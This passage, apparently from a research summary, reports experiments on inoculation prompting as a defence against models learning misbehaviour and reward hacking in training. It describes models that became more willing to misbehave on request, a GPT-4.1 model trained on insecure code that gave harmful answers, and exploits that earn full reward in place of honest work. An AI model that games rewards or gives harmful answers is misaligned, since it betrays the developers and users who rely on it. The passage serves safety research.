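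Longer training may weaken the protection, according to preliminary experiments. Two of the six models also became more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. As in their trivia experiment, inoculation did not fully prevent misbehaviour, and the model later gave harmful answers under some other instructions, including harmless ones.

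Wichers and colleagues didn't test inoculation in reinforcement learning, but they suggest generating rollouts with the ordinary prompt and adding the inoculation instruction only when updating the model, so that the instruction doesn't cause extra cheating. Inoculation helped in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study and in Countdown-Code. But an exploit that still earns full reward can replace honest work during training, even if the cheating doesn't spread to other situations. Removing the bad examples worked better in Countdown-Code, so inoculation is more useful when developers know what kind of cheating their data contains but can't find every instance.
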